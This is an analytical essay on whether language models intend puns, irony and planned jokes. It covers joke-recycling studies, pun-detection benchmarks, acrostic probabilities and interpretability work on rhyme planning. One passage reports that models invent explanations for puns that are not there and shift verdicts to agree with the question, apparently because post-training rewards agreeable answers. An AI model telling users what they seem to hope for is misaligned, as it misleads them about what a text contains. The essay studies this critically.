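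Later work weakens the case for function vectors. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal (almost unrelated in direction) when they came from open-ended and from multiple-choice questions. But someone who intends to give the opposite of a word has the same intention in either format. The researchers also found other vectors that represent concepts more stably.

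A philosopher also named Ward (2026) offers a criterion for directive representations that would also help with deviant causes. They belong in an explanation if they show how a system reaches a particular outcome despite varying conditions. A pattern that merely causes a stray "thyme" to appear in a sentence about hosepipes would not meet this criterion.

Williams finds that language models' states resemble intentions least when it comes to commitment. In the rhyming experiment, several candidate endings were active at once and all of them influenced the line, yet the model could still sample a less likely one. He describes this as biasing the outcome without committing to it. He concludes that language models have states that are like intentions in many respects and unlike them in others, and that there may be no clear yes-or-no answer to whether these states are intentions.

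The missing commitment matters much more for some jokes than for others. Having a prior intention means settling on something in advance and sticking to it, so a model that never commits would have trouble holding a planned punch line through ten turns of conversation. A spontaneous pun doesn't need that stability. Bratman's video-game player hit one of two targets on purpose without having settled on either, so a model's choice of word isn't an accident just because another word was still a candidate at the last moment.

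Williams and several colleagues have since gone somewhat further. In the abstract of "Artificial Artists and their Intentions", they distinguish three kinds of intention that philosophers have required of an artist and argue that all three may arise in at least some generative models.

### What an intended joke would require

The first three conditions below apply to any intended pun, and the next two apply only to more ambitious jokes. Philosophers disagree about whether the last is necessary at all.

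- The model registers both meanings when it writes the word. Otherwise the line may be intentional as an answer but not as a pun.
- The double meaning helps to cause the word, and does so by guiding the choice, so that the model would write something else where the pun did not work.
- The wording depends on the payoff. It becomes less likely when the payoff is impossible or someone has already supplied it, and the change is not just a side effect of the altered prompt.
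- For a delayed joke, the model represents the payoff before it writes the setup. The plan then lasts, or the model reconstructs it from the text, and it affects the steps between.
- For a joke or allusion planted to see whether the user notices, the model represents the user as someone who may or may not catch it, and this affects what it writes. Paul Grice's theory of communication and theories of allusion add further requirements.
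- The model can tell, other than by rereading its own words, that it was joking. Anscombe's question "Why?" presupposes something like this, whereas the counterfactual definitions do not.

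## Coincidence, recalled jokes and selected examples

Jokes by language models usually reach the public one at a time, without the surrounding conversation or a count of the jokes that failed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners, contains several. A system card is a developer's report on a new model and the developer's tests of it, and section 7.9 of this one collects anecdotes. Anthropic claims there that its Opus models "largely recycle" puns available online, while Mythos Preview comes up with decent and seemingly novel ones. One is "The cartographer's marriage fell apart. Too much projection." Projection is a way of drawing the round earth on a flat map, and also the habit of seeing one's own feelings in other people.

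If the pun is new, the model didn't simply repeat it. The model still may not have meant the joke, since a new double meaning can also be an accident.

Anthropic printed three such puns, all following one pattern. Each introduces someone with an intellectual occupation, describes something in that person's private life, and ends on a term or name from the occupation. Programs have filled in joke templates since at least the 1990s. Loakman and colleagues describe JAPE, a program from that decade that built puns from fixed schemas, and a recent system that blanks out the topic words of existing jokes and has a language model fill the gaps. So the puns may be less original than they look. But filling the pattern still required finding "projection", a word that fits both maps and marriages, and human comedians reuse structures too.

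The comparison between the models is based on staff impressions. The day after publication, Anthropic removed a quotation from section 7.9 because Claude Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview, had written it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the quotation was a joke, and the mix-up may have been clerical, but it is awkward because the section contrasts the two models' wit.

### A thousand requests for a joke

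The best-known evidence that language models recycle jokes dates from early 2023. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, in ten different wordings, starting a fresh conversation each time. Over 90% of the 1,008 jokes they received came from the same set of 25, and four jokes made up about half of the total. The most frequent, which appeared 140 times, was about a scarecrow that won an award because he was outstanding in his field. An ordinary web search found all 25 word for word.

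ChatGPT had apparently spliced together some of the remaining jokes. In one known joke, a man puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash, and in another, he puts his watch in the blender because he wants to make time fly. ChatGPT also produced a version in which he puts his *money* in the blender because he wants to make time fly. This has the form of a joke, but the pun needs a watch. "Money" would be a strange choice if ChatGPT had picked the object to fit the double meaning. Such a mistake is better evidence of joking by rote than any number of correct repetitions, because a person who likes a joke may also repeat it.

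Language models have improved a great deal since then, but some still repeat themselves. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten answers from a conventionally trained model to the request "Tell me a funny joke." Three are the joke that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything, which was fourth on the 2023 list. Four are about a chicken that goes to a séance to get to the other side. A model trained by another method gave more varied answers, but one of them no longer works as a joke because the chicken wants to get to the "ouff-side".

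### Why the same joke or name comes back

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the repetition to the people whose ratings developers use in post-training. People tend to prefer familiar text. In simplified notation, Zhang and colleagues model the reward $R$ for a reply $y$ as

$$R(y) = Q(y) + \alpha \log p_0(y) + \text{noise}$$

where $Q(y)$ is how good the reply really is and $p_0(y)$ is its probability under the model before this training. If $\alpha$ is positive, raters reward a reply for being typical. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct and estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model they used to measure typicality.

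Among equally good replies, the best policy under this reward gives each reply a probability proportional to $p_0(y)^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose $\gamma$ is 5, a made-up value. If the original model was twice as likely to tell the atoms joke as another equally funny joke, the trained model is $2^5 = 32$ times as likely to tell it.

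Recall is still a possible explanation, though. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several replies with the probability of each, the diversity of their creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. A bare request for a joke therefore shows a model's most probable joke but little of its full range. A conversation about thyme also changes which jokes are probable, so we can't use the 2023 result to determine whether "thyme will tell" was recalled text.

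The same kind of bias could explain recurring references. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview brought up Mark Fisher, a British cultural theorist, in several unrelated conversations about philosophy. When asked to say more about him, it gave replies such as "I was hoping you'd ask about Fisher." This reply is weak evidence that the model had mentioned Fisher to prompt the question, because the model wrote it after the question, when it was a natural way to continue. The fact that the name recurs in unrelated conversations also suggests a general tendency rather than a plan for any one of them.

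Such a tendency can come from a small part of the training data, so a favourite reference need not be common there. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for 20,000 stories without giving them a subject. About half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and over a quarter contained the name Elias, which was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary novels. The researchers could look for the source in one of the models, OLMo, because its training data is public. Of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 most characteristic words. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that those few stories had a disproportionate influence, but this is an inference, because they did not retrain the model without them.

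A clearer case comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, which reports that the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which it had unknowingly given high rewards to such metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. By those figures, goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. A user who saw a goblin in an answer about spreadsheets might have taken it for a joke meant for her, although it was a result of training.

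### How to check whether a joke is new

A web search can show that a joke already exists, but a joke that the search doesn't find may still be old. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and a search engine covers only part of that. The joke could have come from a private dataset or a page that has since been deleted. An exact search also misses the same pun in different words. Jentzsch and Kersting had to group by hand two versions of a joke about a "two-tired" bicycle, one in which it fell over and one in which it couldn't stand up by itself.

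Finding an earlier version of a pun does not prove that the model recalled it, because two writers can think of the same pun independently. "Projection", for example, is an obvious word to try in a joke about a cartographer. Anthropic's phrase "seemingly novel" is suitably cautious, but section 7.9 does not explain how anyone checked for novelty.

Researchers also measure novelty automatically, for example by counting how many of a text's n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, do not occur in a reference collection. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, compared this measure with 8,618 judgements by expert writers. About 91% of the expressions in the most novel quarter were not considered creative by the writers. One reason is that a sentence may be new only because it went wrong, like the one about the man who puts money in a blender to make time fly.

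Another method turns each joke into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists. *HumorPlanSearch* (2025) describes a joke generator that discards any joke whose similarity to one already kept is 0.75 or more, on a scale where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The filter removed 18% of the jokes on average. It can catch a paraphrase that an n-gram count would miss, but it compares the jokes only with each other, so a batch of 20 very different jokes could still all be old ones.

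It is often easier to make recall unlikely from the start. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes an entry in a competition that gives each system a headline, a pair of words that the joke must include, or both. A stored joke is unlikely to contain an odd pair of words, although a stored template could still fit them. In the herb garden example, an experimenter could replace thyme with lovage. Lovage has far fewer ready-made puns, so a good callback about it would be harder to explain as a pun recalled from a garden sign.

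### Words that appear by accident

The probability of a coincidence is easier to calculate for hidden words than for puns. In an acrostic, the first letters of successive lines spell a word or message. Suppose a user notices that the first letters of a model's four-line poem spell a word, and wonders whether the model hid it there for her.

The numbers here are illustrative. If every line begins with a random letter and all 26 letters are equally likely, there are $26^4 = 456{,}976$ possible sequences. If 4,000 of them are words that the user would recognise, the chance of an accidental word is

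$$\frac{4{,}000}{26^4} \approx 0.9\%$$

A thousand poems would then contain about nine accidental acrostics. *AcrosticSleuth* (Fedchin, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a lottery, in which each person's chance of winning is tiny but someone still wins.

Now suppose that a model plants a word in one poem out of 1,000, and that the user always finds it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a particular find was planted is

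$$\frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.00875} \approx 10\%$$

Among 1,000 poems, we would expect about one planted word and nine accidents. Finding such a word raises the probability that it was planted from 0.1% to 10%, but an accident is still much more likely.

In real text, some letters begin lines more often than others. Fedchin and colleagues estimate the chance of a particular accidental word by multiplying the frequencies of its letters as initials. If 4% of lines begin with M, 7% with I, 2% with N and 16% with T, "MINT" has a chance of about 1 in 112,000, four times as high as with equal frequencies. "JINX" would be far less likely than with equal frequencies, because hardly any lines begin with X. The total chance for all 4,000 words could therefore go up or down. If it rose to 2%, the chance that the user's find was planted would be only 5%.

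Multiplying also assumes that the lines are independent, which is doubtful for poems by language models. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated over 1.1 million poems with 16 models and found that many shared stock openings. Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", so at least one in six of their poems starts with I, compared with one in 26 if the letters were equally likely. A model with such habits could repeatedly spell the same word by accident, so even a repeated acrostic might not be deliberate.

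A word that fits the topic is much stronger evidence. Suppose the poem is about the herb garden and that any planted word would fit it. If only 20 of the 4,000 words fit, the chance of an accidental match is about 1 in 23,000, and the probability that the word was planted rises to 96%. That figure holds only if the user chose the 20 words before she looked. Afterwards, she might also be impressed by "PATH", "WAIT", "GROW" or "TIME". If she would have accepted any of 500 words, the probability falls to 48%.

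She may also have looked in more places than she remembers. Fedchin and colleagues note that Roman authors also hid words in the last letters of lines and along diagonals. The table shows how much these choices matter. Its second row uses the made-up 2% from above, and its third assumes five independent patterns, each with the original 0.9% chance.

| What would have counted as a find | Accidental finds per 1,000 poems | Probability that a find was planted |
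|---|---:|---:|
| Any of 4,000 words, equal letter frequencies | 9 | 10% |
| The same words, with uneven frequencies that raise the total to 2% | 20 | 5% |
| Any of 4,000 words in any of five patterns | 43 | 2% |
| Any of 500 words that seem apt afterwards | 1.1 | 48% |
| Any of 20 apt words fixed beforehand | 0.04 | 96% |

Scholars have had the same trouble with human authors. Some argue that Virgil deliberately spelled "MARS" with the first letters of four lines in the *Aeneid*, citing nearby Latin words for war. Fedchin and colleagues object that these critics never considered how probable the four letters were. Their own program ranked the acrostic very low, mainly because it is short. By contrast, the first 14 paragraphs of a work by Thomas Hobbes spell "THOMAS OF HOBBES". If every letter were equally likely, the chance of getting exactly those 14 would be about one in 65 billion billion.

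A long acrostic in a language model's output rules out coincidence but not recall. The first letters of the lines in a Lewis Carroll poem spell "ALICE PLEASANCE LIDDELL", and a model that had memorised the poem could reproduce the name without representing the acrostic at all.

Nobody can list all possible puns in the same way, but an experimenter could estimate how often they occur by accident. She could collect sentences about thyme from seed catalogues and count how many still make sense with "time" in its place. If many do, coincidence is enough to explain the pun in "thyme will fill the gap".

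### Favourite quotes and missing transcripts

People share the replies that strike them, so even rare accidents will appear in screenshots. If one reply in 100,000 contained a remarkable accidental joke, ten million replies would contain 100 of them. Matthews and Hamilton also point out the opposite effect, where repetitive output can look unique to a user who sees only the replies she receives.

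Anthropic presents the chapter containing the anecdotes as illustrative and warns that the behaviour might not appear in another setting. Several of the jokes, which Anthropic calls some of its favourites, come from a bot on the company's internal chat. The bot had instructions to speak up when it had "something thoughtful or funny to contribute", so its jokes were not entirely unprompted, even when nobody had asked for one.

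In one of these examples, an employee asked which training run the bot would undo, and it answered, "whichever one taught me to say 'i don't have preferences'". Anthropic checked the assessment the bot had made when it decided to post. The bot had rated the reply 8 out of 10 and labelled it a recursive joke about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a kind of post-training based on people's ratings. It wrote this label before anyone could have laughed or asked about the joke, so it did not invent the label to please an audience. The bot had therefore classed the reply as a joke by the time it posted it, but the label doesn't show whether the joke had guided the wording.

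Another conversation comes closer to a joke that the reader has to notice. After a user pointed out that Mythos Preview tends to wind conversations down too early, the model replied that it was trying not to end, described a pressure towards the final period, and stopped mid-sentence. When the user asked about the break, the model claimed it was deliberate. The break fits the subject of the reply, which makes a random fault less likely, but Anthropic prints only an excerpt from one conversation. A log would show whether the model had produced the marker that ends a reply or had reached a length limit. Repeated runs from the same point would show how often it stops that way, and runs of conversations on other subjects would show whether it also happens there.

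A brief search found no first-hand user report of a model hiding wordplay or an allusion to test its reader, though a longer search might. To be useful, such a report would need the full conversation, including any hidden instructions, the exact model, and repeated runs. It would also need to state how many other conversations the user had looked through, since the table above shows how quickly a find weakens as evidence when there are more chances to make one.

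She could then rerun the conversation from just before the suspicious remark. Suppose "thyme will fill the gap" appears in 60 of 100 reruns, and the model returns to the pun in only two of those 60. The first remark would then look like ordinary advice that occasionally leads to a callback. If the wording were rare and a callback nearly always followed it, coincidence would be a poor explanation. The model might have planned the joke, or it might simply be more likely to make a second pun once the first is in the text.

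## Whether a model registers both meanings of a pun

A language model can't intend a pun unless it registers both readings. Most experiments on this ask a model about a finished sentence. If the model can't find the second meaning, it probably didn't use that meaning when it wrote a similar line. Finding it doesn't show that the model used it while writing, however, because the model may have worked it out only when asked.

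### Naming the two meanings

The most direct test gives a model a pun, points out the punning word and asks what that word means. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *PunGraph* on 1,298 puns whose two meanings share a spelling. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, gave at least one correct meaning for 98.5% of them and both for 76.3%. For Qwen-3.5-27B, a smaller model from 2026, the figures were 97.6% and 69.0%. So GPT-4o found only one of the two meanings in 22% of the puns, and Qwen in 29%.

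The scoring may exaggerate these misses, since a program compared each answer with a reference definition and could reject a correct answer that was worded unusually. But the puns come from the 2017 competition, so the models' training data may include explanations of them.

For puns on sound, such as "thyme" for "time", the model has to name the word the sentence leaves out. GPT-4o did this for 82% of the puns and Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, for 40%. Many of Qwen's wrong guesses sounded little like the word in the sentence. Language models receive tokens, not sound, so they have to learn from text that "thyme" and "time" sound alike. When Su and colleagues gave Qwen a list of similar-sounding words to choose from, its score rose considerably. But they retested it only on puns it had got wrong, so its score could hardly have fallen.

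A model that represents sound poorly can also use a familiar idiom to find the second word in a pun. If it knows the phrase "time will tell", it can get from "thyme will tell" to "time" without representing how either word sounds.

### Sentences that only look like puns

A model could also call a sentence a pun because it has the form of one. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) gives an example of how well a model can score from form alone. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, scored 92.5% on a standard collection of puns and non-puns after training on part of it, about the same as GPT-4o's best score. On newly collected puns it scored 64%. These are F1 scores, which fall both when a model misses puns and when it labels non-puns as puns. Many puns in the standard collection follow common joke patterns, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest." Of the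 173 test sentences that contained one of six such patterns, 171 were puns.

The researchers therefore built a dataset called PunnyPattern, with 100 puns and 100 non-puns for each of the six patterns. One of the puns is "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke", and its non-pun counterpart ends in "chaotic" instead of "a joke". They tested seven models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral 3, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from R1. When GPT-4o called a sentence a pun, it was right 97.9% of the time on the standard collection but only 79.7% of the time on PunnyPattern, and the other six models also became less reliable. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, recognised 98% of the real puns but, judging by its figures, also accepted about 43% of the non-puns.

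A second dataset, PunBreak, is built from 200 puns, each ruined in four ways by replacing the pun word. In "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", the hidden phrase is "drag on". The ruined versions end in "wyvern" (similar in meaning to the pun word), "prolong" (similar in meaning to the hidden phrase), "brag gone" (nonsense that sounds similar) and "tick" (a random word). A model should classify all four as non-puns. All seven models correctly classified roughly 80% or more of ordinary non-puns. But GPT-4o, the best overall, was right on only 33% of the sentences with similar-sounding nonsense, and on at most 59% of any of the four kinds. Zangari and Marcuzzo report that accuracy started above 83% and fell by an average of 15% on PunnyPattern and 50% on PunBreak.

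The models also invented explanations for puns that weren't there. When the researchers replaced the ambiguous word "attention" in one sentence with "ukulele", GPT-4o still called the sentence a pun and explained it using two words that sound too different to make one. Five native English speakers examined 80 wrong answers from each of three models. In 66 of GPT-4o's answers, the sentence didn't support a meaning the model had given, and in 50 the two words were too different to make a pun. GPT-4o gave a word a meaning it doesn't have in only nine answers.

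So GPT-4o usually identified the words' meanings correctly, and its typical mistake was to report a second meaning where there was none. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that models sometimes repair the joke, such as by reading "wyvern" as "dragon". A model that does this has registered both meanings of the original pun but failed to detect that the new sentence doesn't have both. That failure still matters for intention, because a writer who chooses "thyme" for its double meaning has to be able to tell that "sage will tell" doesn't have one.

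### Newly written puns

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2025) wrote puns of a single form for a dataset called Phunny. One example is their paper's title, *What do you call a dog that is incontrovertibly true?*, to which the answer is "dogma". They searched the web for each pun, discarded 20 that already existed and kept 350. They then made 700 fakes by swapping the subject, such as replacing "rat" with "pet" in "What do you call a rat that thinks logically? Rational". Models had to explain the real puns, reject the fakes, supply missing punchlines and write new puns about a given subject. Sixty people provided a comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

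| | Explaining real puns | Rejecting fakes | Supplying the punchline | Writing a new pun |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3-mini | 78.3 | 4.7 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 16.2 | 79.9 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 70.0 | 29.3 | 67.3 | 25.5 |
| People | 87.9 | 90.9 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did better than people at supplying punchlines and writing puns, yet it accepted nearly every fake pun. Asked about a van that draws maps, it defended "cartographer" as wordplay, although the pun depends on the word "car". When it chose its own subjects, all of its puns were valid, but only 38% of the subjects were distinct, compared with 82% for people.

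The high scores for supplying punchlines are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can find the answer without registering that it is a joke. "Dogma" starts with "dog" and fits a definition, so a model can find it as one would a crossword answer. Some of the supposed errors in explanation are also debatable. For "What do you call a car that fixes things? Carpenter", o3-mini objected that a carpenter works with wood and a mechanic fixes cars. Cocchieri and colleagues count this as a failure to get the pun, but it is a fair criticism of the clue.

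Newer models still see puns that aren't there, at least in pictures. *I See What You Did There* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several models from late 2025 on captioned images. In one image, two pears hold hands above the words "We make a great pear". In the fake version the fruits are apples, so the pun on "pair" is gone. When the researchers simply asked whether each item was a pun, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 recognised 93% of the puns on sound but rejected only 38% of the matching fakes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rejected 27% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 13%.

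GPT-5.1 rejected far more of the fakes, 91%, when it also had to name the two words and their meanings and explain the joke, although it recognised only 79% of the real puns. Gemini rose to 69% and Claude to 35%. The wording of the question also mattered. When Xu and colleagues asked whether the item was *not* a pun, GPT-5.1 rejected 58% of the fakes even without having to explain anything. Some of the false alarms may therefore come from a tendency to agree with the question.

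A search found no repeat of PunBreak or Phunny on the leading models of 2026, so their exact figures may be out of date. The results for GPT-5.1 suggest that a strong model can now tell most fake puns from real ones if it has to explain how the pun works, but often fails to when it only has to answer yes or no.

### Whether a joking context brings out puns

These tests measure how models judge wordplay, while Neural Mechanics' *Do LLMs Know What a Pun Is?* looks at what they write. It is a demonstration from the computer scientist David Bau's course on the inner workings of neural networks, not a peer-reviewed paper. It uses 205 sentences that are missing their last word and can end either plainly or with a pun. For example, "The crab never shared his toys because he was" can end in "greedy" or "shellfish". Five Llama models, ranging from 3 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable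 numbers in a network), completed the sentences. The smallest chose a pun 16% of the time and the largest 41%. For the crab sentence, the two smallest always wrote "greedy" and the largest always wrote "shellfish".

The main experiment used 50 sentences that the models normally completed with a plain word. Each came after two other sentences, which ended in plain words in one version and in puns in the other. According to *Experiments*, a companion page, the share of punning completions after the puns rose from 0% to 2% in the 3B model and from 8% to 10% in the 8B model. It rose from 14% to 52% in one 70B model, from 14% to 50% in another, and from 22% to 64% in the 405B model.

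Two percentage points is only one of the 50 sentences, so the small models showed practically no effect. In the largest model, the preceding puns changed the result by 21 sentences. *Experiments* describes a "sharp phase transition" between 8 and 70 billion parameters, but it includes no model between those sizes, so the change could be gradual.

The large models could therefore make puns that they normally didn't make, and a joking context brought them out. This is relevant to the herb garden, where an accidental "thyme will fill the gap" could make a later pun more likely if the model takes it as a joke. But the experiment doesn't show that anything in the network represents a double meaning. Take the sentence "The dangerous iPhone was arrested and charged with", where the punning answer is "battery". Suppose that the network scores each possible word $w$ by adding up two separate associations:

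$$s(w) = a(w, \text{charged with}) + a(w, \text{iPhone}), \qquad P(w) \propto e^{s(w)}$$

In a made-up example, "charged with" adds 3 to the score for "assault" and "iPhone" adds 0, while each adds 2 to the score for "battery". The totals are 3 and 4, so "battery" is $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times as probable as "assault". Both meanings of "battery" raised its score, but nothing in this calculation represents the fact that the word has two meanings here, let alone that this makes a joke. The preceding puns could raise the score for "battery" further just by making words that are common in jokes more probable. They could also help a model recall a joke it has memorised, and larger models may have memorised more jokes.

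An experimenter could test this by removing the iPhone from the prompt. If preceding puns raise the probability of "battery" just as much after "The dangerous man was arrested and charged with", they favour the word itself. If they raise it much more when the iPhone is there, the model is responding to the word's fit with both the phone and the criminal charge. That would be evidence of something like a preference for words with two meanings, which is closer to what an intended pun requires.

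### Looking for the second meaning inside the network

Neural Mechanics lists finding an internal representation of puns as a next step. One of its class exercises uses the logit lens, a method that converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the next token they would favour. If a model "gets" a pun, both meanings might be visible in these intermediate predictions. In another exercise, students compare a model's activations on 20 to 30 puns with those on as many ordinary sentences. These are exercises, not findings, and a search turned up no study that locates both meanings of a pun in a model's activations.

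Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, labels one feature in Google's small Gemma 2 model "puns or humorous wordplay within text". A language model wrote that label, and such labels can mislead. Neuronpedia shows two automatic labels for one feature in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The first is "puns or wordplay in text", but the second describes a feature that responds to the word "pun" itself. A feature of that kind would be active in a review of a comedy show and might not respond to "thyme will tell".

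Linear probes have a similar problem, since a probe that separates puns from other sentences may have found the double meaning or just the pattern "Old ... never die". When Zangari and Marcuzzo plotted RoBERTa's activations for the standard collection, puns and non-puns were partly separate before the model had any training on puns, and the clusters often matched such patterns. Neural Mechanics' *Probing* (2026), a set of lecture slides, covers a control in which the same kind of probe is trained on meaningless labels. If it does nearly as well on those, it is probably memorising the examples. But the control doesn't rule out that the probe relies on a real pattern that tends to accompany puns. Sentences like those in PunBreak are better for testing this, because they keep the pattern and remove the pun.

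Even a good probe would show only that the information is present. Suppressing the representation of "time" would test whether it helps to produce "thyme". The experimenter should compare the probability of "thyme" with that of other herbs rather than with that of "time", because the suppression also makes "time" less likely. She should also check that the suppression doesn't make the model write "thyme" less often in a soup recipe, where there is no pun. The experiment is demanding because "thyme" is the first word of the reply, so the network would have to represent the idiom before writing any of it.

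### Judging its own irony

An ironic remark also has two readings, praise on the surface and criticism underneath. In *Me, Myself and Irony*, Veale (2025) tested whether a model can recognise irony in its own work. He asked GPT-4o-mini for 1,000 comparisons of the form "X is the Y of Z" and for another 1,000 that were meant to be ironic, such as "Lady Gaga is the Jane Austen of understatement". He then asked the same model, in fresh conversations, how likely each comparison was to be ironic.

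When one comparison is drawn at random from each set, GPT-4o-mini rated the ironic one higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random ratings. It also named admiration as the likely emotion behind 69% of the comparisons it had written to be ironic.

The model was much better at rating the ingredients of irony. Veale treats irony as praise that is too implausible to take at face value. He had the model rate how positive and how believable each comparison was, from 0 to 100, and combined the two ratings:

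$$\text{insincerity} = \text{positivity} \times \frac{100 - \text{believability}}{100}$$

Lady Gaga's comparison scored 50 for positivity and 10 for believability, which gives a combined score of 45. "Elon Musk is the Tony Stark of real-world innovation" scored 90 on both, which gives 9. This measure picked out the comparison from the ironic set about 81% of the time.

The Musk comparison also came from the ironic set, although it reads as sincere praise. Many others in the set fail in the same way, so even a perfect judge of irony would not have scored 100%, and the 58% is somewhat better than it looks. By Veale's strictest criteria, only about 5% of the model's ironic comparisons succeeded, compared with 11% of a collection people had posted on the web. Llama 3.3 reached 19.5%, and a reasoning model reached 12.5%, even though it wrote out doubts about its attempts as it made them.

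Veale concludes that models grasp the ingredients of irony well enough "to allow them to act intentionally". The ratings show that GPT-4o-mini can make the judgements needed to recognise irony when asked the right questions. But Veale chose the questions and the formula, and the model had written the comparisons before it rated anything. For the model to be ironic on purpose, judgements like these would have to affect what it writes or which of its drafts it keeps.

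### Making jokes without being able to explain them

A model that explains puns badly may still have understood them when it made them. A child can tell a joke at just the right moment and be unable to say why it is funny. Veale makes a similar point about irony, which speakers use without needing a formal definition. A search found no psychological study that measures how much better people are at punning than at explaining puns, but the gap is familiar enough that a poor explanation alone should count as only weak evidence that a model missed the pun.

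However, this defence doesn't cover fake puns. A child who can't explain "thyme will tell" may still find "parsley will tell" pointless, and her reaction is part of our evidence that she gets the joke. The people in Cocchieri and colleagues' study were about as good at rejecting fake puns as at writing real ones, while o3-mini scored 4.7% on the first task and 93.5% on the second. The ordinary difficulty people have in explaining jokes doesn't account for that gap.

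A better defence of the models is that a chat model's verdict may be weak evidence of what guides its writing. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that post-training, which rewards agreeable answers, leads models to read puns into sentences that don't contain them. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict when the question changed, which fits this suspicion. A model could be good at telling which words make puns and still say yes when a user seems to be hoping for one.

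An experimenter can test whether a model registers a pun without asking it for a verdict. She could write a garden conversation that mentions thyme and parsley equally often, stop it just before the final reply, and compare the probabilities the model gives each herb as the next word. If "thyme" is likely and "parsley" very unlikely, the model's writing distinguishes the pun from the non-pun, whatever its answers to questions suggest. She would need to repeat the test with newly invented puns to rule out recall.

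## Whether a model chooses a word before writing towards it

"Thyme will tell" opens with its pun, so nothing in the reply leads up to it. Other jokes need preparation. In the Mythos Preview joke about the cartographer whose marriage failed because of "too much projection", the last word is funny only because the first sentence mentions a mapmaker. The finished joke would read the same whether the model already represented "projection" when it wrote "cartographer" or started on a cartographer's marriage and then found a word that suits both maps and marriages.

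The same question arises in rhyming verse, where the last word of a line has to rhyme and the words before it have to lead to it sensibly. Rhyme is also easier to study than humour, because a program can check in a pronouncing dictionary whether two words rhyme, and the experimenter knows in advance where the rhyme should fall. Researchers have therefore studied planning mainly in rhyming couplets.

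### A carrot and a rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found features for "rabbit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line without regard to its ending and choosing "rabbit" only at the last word, when the need for a rhyme and the subject of carrots and hunger would make it the most likely choice.

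To find such features, the researchers trained a substitute network that approximately reproduces Claude's activations using 30 million features, many of which a person can interpret. They then traced which features activated which others. In the couplet, the "it" of "grab it" activated features for words with a similar ending. At the line break, those features activated others for candidate rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the next line, the "rabbit" features helped produce that word.

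Such a trace describes the substitute network, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by steering Claude itself. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem, trying this at one token after another. It affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. A change made that early can't have worked by making "green" more likely as the next word, because several other words come before the last one.

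The "rabbit" features also influenced the words before the rhyme, even though a model could choose a rhyme early without writing towards it. They promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". A hungry man can be like a rabbit, so "like" allows the line to end with that word. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model switched to wording that suited "habit". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, give the new line as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

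Changing the "rabbit" feature changed what the model went on to write, so in Anscombe's terms the feature is closer to the shopper's list than to the detective's. Williams, however, doubts that it amounts to a commitment.

Lindsey and colleagues also added the features for "rabbit" and "green" to a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the line ended with the added word. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither new line rhymes, but each leads sensibly to its last word.

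The 70% measures how well a word chosen by the experimenters can control a line, not how often Claude plans by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the substitute network lacked features for some words, or the model doesn't always plan. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they publish the successes. So the experiment is good evidence that a language model can choose a word and write towards it, but it doesn't establish how common this is.

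### Representing a word and planning for it

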